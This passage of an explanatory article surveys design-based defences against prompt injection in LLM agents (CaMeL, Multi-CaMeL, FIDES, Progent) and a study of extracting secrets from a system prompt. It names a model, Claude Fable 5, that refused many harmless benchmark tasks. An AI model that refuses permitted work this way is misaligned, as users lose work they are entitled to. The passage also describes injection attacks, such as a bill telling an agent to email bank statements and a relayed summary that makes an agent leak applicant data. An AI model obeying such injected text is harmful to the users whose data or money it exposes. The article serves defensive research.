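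Companies that run agents could supply part of the missing information from their logs of what the agents read and did. They could publish how many inputs they scanned, how many contained injections and how many of those injections the agent obeyed. These counts would still miss injections that neither the detector nor a human reviewer recognised, the same bias that *BrowseSafe++* has. Companies could estimate how many were missed by checking a random sample of unflagged inputs by hand, although the sample would have to be large if attacks were very rare.

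## Defences that limit what an agent can do

Benchmarks, competitions and incident reports cover only attacks that somebody tried, so a better attack can overturn a good result. An argument from an agent's design doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on which attacks were tried. For example, an agent with no tool for sending email can't forward anyone's inbox, whatever text it reads.

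*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Removing tools is the crudest way to achieve this, and it doesn't help when the user's task needs the dangerous tool. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent instead leave the tools in place and restrict how the agent can use them.

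### How CaMeL pays a bill

CaMeL, a working system that Google DeepMind built in 2025, builds on an idea from the developer Simon Willison. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models, one that can use tools but never reads untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed the system after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

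*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in a certain file.

1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of each tool, but not the bill. It writes a short Python program that reads the file, extracts the amount and the account number, and sends a payment.
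2. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the text of the bill in a variable and labels it as untrusted. The planning model never receives this text.
3. The program passes the text to the second, quarantined model, which returns an amount and an account number. Both inherit the untrusted label.
4. Before sending the payment, the interpreter checks it against a policy, which is a rule written in code. Here the rule might be that an account number from an untrusted source must match one of the user's saved payees.
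5. If the number matches, the payment goes through. If not, the interpreter can block it or ask the user to confirm, as TechSpot describes.

Suppose an attacker has added an instruction to the bill to email the user's bank statements to a stranger. The quarantined model might try to follow it, but that model has no email tool. The planning model also finished writing the program before anything opened the file, so the program has no step that sends email.

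If the attacker replaced the account number with their own, the program would still run as planned and try to pay the attacker. Only the policy would stop that payment. The policy would not stop an inflated payment to the real electricity company unless it also limited the amount. Policies are needed to protect the data that actions use, because the fixed program protects only the choice of actions.

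### What the design guarantees

The fixed program provides what Peters-Gill and colleagues call *control-flow integrity*, which means the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the plan runs. For example, if the program pays overdue bills and sets reminders for the others, a false due date can trigger a payment, but it can't add a third action.

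This is a claim about the maximum over all attacks, which a fixed benchmark can't measure. Let $u$ be the user's request in test case $c$, and let $F(u)$ be the set of all action sequences that the program allows. Whatever the injected text $a$, the agent's actions stay within $F(u)$. If the attacker's goal requires actions outside that set, then

$$p(c,a) = 0 \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \max_a\, p(c,a) = 0.$$

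The result covers texts that nobody has written yet, at any query budget, but it depends on several assumptions.

These defences require the user's request to be trustworthy, because any text the user pastes into it from a stranger also reaches the planning model. The tools must be trustworthy too, an assumption that *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) identifies as common among such defences.

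According to Ma and colleagues, CaMeL is structurally immune to reworded injections only if its policies are correct. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that every tool has its own policy function, so a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated or inconsistent rules.

The software also has to enforce the design correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands, in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), found that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track some of the ways untrusted data influences a program. Suppose a variable starts as "no", and the program changes it to "yes" if an untrusted document contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable stays "no" and can keep its trusted label, even though its value depended on the document.

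### When one agent instructs another

Even if every agent meets these conditions, a group of agents may not. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents to summarise some job applicants from a database that contained an injection, and to send the summary to a coworker on Slack. Each agent ran its own copy of CaMeL. The database agent and the coordinating agent handled the text as data, so their programs didn't change. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the injection as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

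The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such system with more than one agent and an untrusted tool has some request for which injected text can change the plan. Their solution, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions.

The test of Multi-CaMeL used MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Across five models, with 949 attacked cases each, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 cases, all of which crossed from one agent to another, as in the Slack example. The tests used no policies, so they are evidence only about the fixed plans, which would not have stopped a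 false account number on a bill.

### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the planning model choose its next step as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Labels combine when data does. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ may read one document, and $B$, $C$ and $D$ may read another, the permitted readers of a text based on both are

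$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}.$$

Ordinary code enforces rules on tool calls. An agent may take a consequential action only if it based the decision on trusted data, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model by storing it in variables. If the planning model needs information from that text, a quarantined model can give a yes-or-no answer, which limits the attacker's influence to one bit.

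On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o and a fixed attack, Costa and colleagues counted 152 attacks that actually succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES. None succeeded against the basic agent either when it ran under the same rules as FIDES, so the security came from the rules. FIDES improved utility, completing about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under those rules.

The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The developer of a real product would have to decide which data to trust without knowing where attacks will come from.

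Progent doesn't label data and relies instead on the policy that a language model writes from the user's request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, also let that model propose a new policy $P'$ as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current policy $P$ allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change needs approval. This guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but not that the original policy was right or that the approver is careful. In the designers' main AgentDojo test, the system approved every expansion automatically, and the ASR was 1.0%. That result is therefore evidence about the model that wrote the policies more than about the guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the ASR was 0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviews might not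 be much of a burden.

### What stays outside the guarantee

An attacker can still corrupt the content of an answer. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of them can make the quarantined model write an empty or false summary, which the agent then sends to the right person, as planned. The summary could also repeat a hidden instruction to a human reader, who might follow it. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that persuade an agent to favour the attacker's product among valid options. For example, if the user asks for a good hotel, the agent can book the attacker's hotel without departing from the plan.

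Requests that leave the choice of action to a document are even harder to handle. An agent told to do everything on a to-do list can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list. Costa and colleagues found that many banking tasks failed under FIDES for this reason, because reading a file and following its instructions makes the next decision untrusted. They classified the right actions as dependent on the data in about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, compared with 5% of its workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks. AutoDojo's attacks also worked best on loosely specified requests, so these designs tend to block tasks where protection matters most.

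Some information can also leak indirectly. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see the order of an agent's tool calls may learn something about the private data behind them, and their guarantee doesn't cover leaks through timing.

### The cost in completed tasks

In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the lost utility came from making the agent commit to a plan before it saw the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program.

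The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. AssetOpsBench is a separate benchmark about industrial equipment, with tasks such as identifying which of a cooling unit's sensors could reveal overheating.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.9% |
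| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 26.8% |

On AssetOpsBench, the average loss was about 25 percentage points, of which 21.6 came from giving each agent its own CaMeL and only 3.2 from the extra protection between agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the loss in performance tends to shrink as models improve. This fits GPT-5.5's loss of 8 points on AssetOpsBench and the far larger losses of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both benchmarks. But Fable 5 lost about 20 points on AssetOpsBench, and GPT-5.5 lost about 20 on MultiAgentDojo, so the losses were still large for strong models. Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo figures are also hard to interpret because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the setting looked like a security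 test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Other tests also found large losses of utility. Ma and colleagues report that CaMeL reduced benign utility more than any other defence on four of their five models. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had an ASR of 2.5% and a utility of 27.5% on newly generated cases, while another defence had an ASR of 7.5% and a utility of 90%. Many companies would reasonably choose the second defence for low-stakes work, although these ASRs don't show how well either defence would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it.

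### Two scores of 0%

GPT-5.5 had an ASR of 0.0% on MultiAgentDojo both with Multi-CaMeL and without any CaMeL. Judged by these scores alone, Multi-CaMeL lowered the model's utility by about 20 points and made it no more secure.

The two zeros support different conclusions. Without CaMeL, the score shows only that the benchmark's texts failed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of general robustness. GPT-5.5 did much worse against the adaptive attacks in *BrowseSafe++*. With Multi-CaMeL, there is reason to expect better wording would not help an attacker whose goal requires a tool call outside the plan.

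Tests are still necessary, because the design argument doesn't cover how many tasks the agent will complete, and its assumptions may be false in a particular product. A single successful attack can reveal a mistake in the policies, the labels or the code. The most useful tests attack those parts, for example where data crosses between agents, rather than rewording the same injection. CaMeL's ASR of 2.5% in *The Devil is in the Context* is a reason to look for such a mistake, although it is probably only one case out of 40.

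Each implementation of a design also needs its own tests. *INFUSE* (2026) tested controls modelled on CaMeL and Progent with five models. Nine of the ten confidence intervals for the attack success rate overlapped with those of the undefended agents. The Progent version also reduced utility by 64% to 75%, relative to the undefended agent, on three of the four models with utility figures. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which worked at the command-line level. A command-line tool can do so many things that rules about tool calls may be too coarse to separate safe uses from harmful ones.

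### Filtering known secrets

A much simpler rule in ordinary code can also succeed where a model fails. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets, including a login token, into the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model tried to extract them, revising its attacks over up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each. The attacker played the user, so the study tested direct injection rather than injection through content an agent reads, such as a stranger's email.

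The researchers compared nine configurations. A list of security rules in the prompt held until round 49, delimiters until round 84, a ranking of instructions until round 247, and rules at both ends of the prompt until round 277. The only two configurations that never leaked had an output filter, which is application code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe add up to 30,000.

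This result of zero leaks is weak evidence because the filter and the scoring both searched for exact matches. A reply that encoded or reworded a secret would have passed the filter and been scored as no leak, as the researchers acknowledge. Their conclusion that every defence relying on the model broke is also too strong. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a whole secret. The worst leak scored 0.10, and revealing one secret would have scored at least 0.30. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

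Known secrets are also much easier to filter than harmful actions. The developer knows the three secrets in advance, so code can search for them, but no one can list every harmful payment in the same way, because the same transfer can be correct for one user and theft for another. Application code isn't enough by itself. Deep and colleagues also tested an input filter that combined fixed patterns with a model-based classifier. It failed at round 39, sooner than any of the prompt-based defences, because attackers can phrase a request in endless ways. CaMeL and FIDES don't have to recognise harm. They track where data came from, which code can do more reliably.

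For secrets such as passwords, Deep and colleagues recommend the even safer option of keeping them out of the prompt and letting a separate service use them. The model then can't reveal them because it never receives them.
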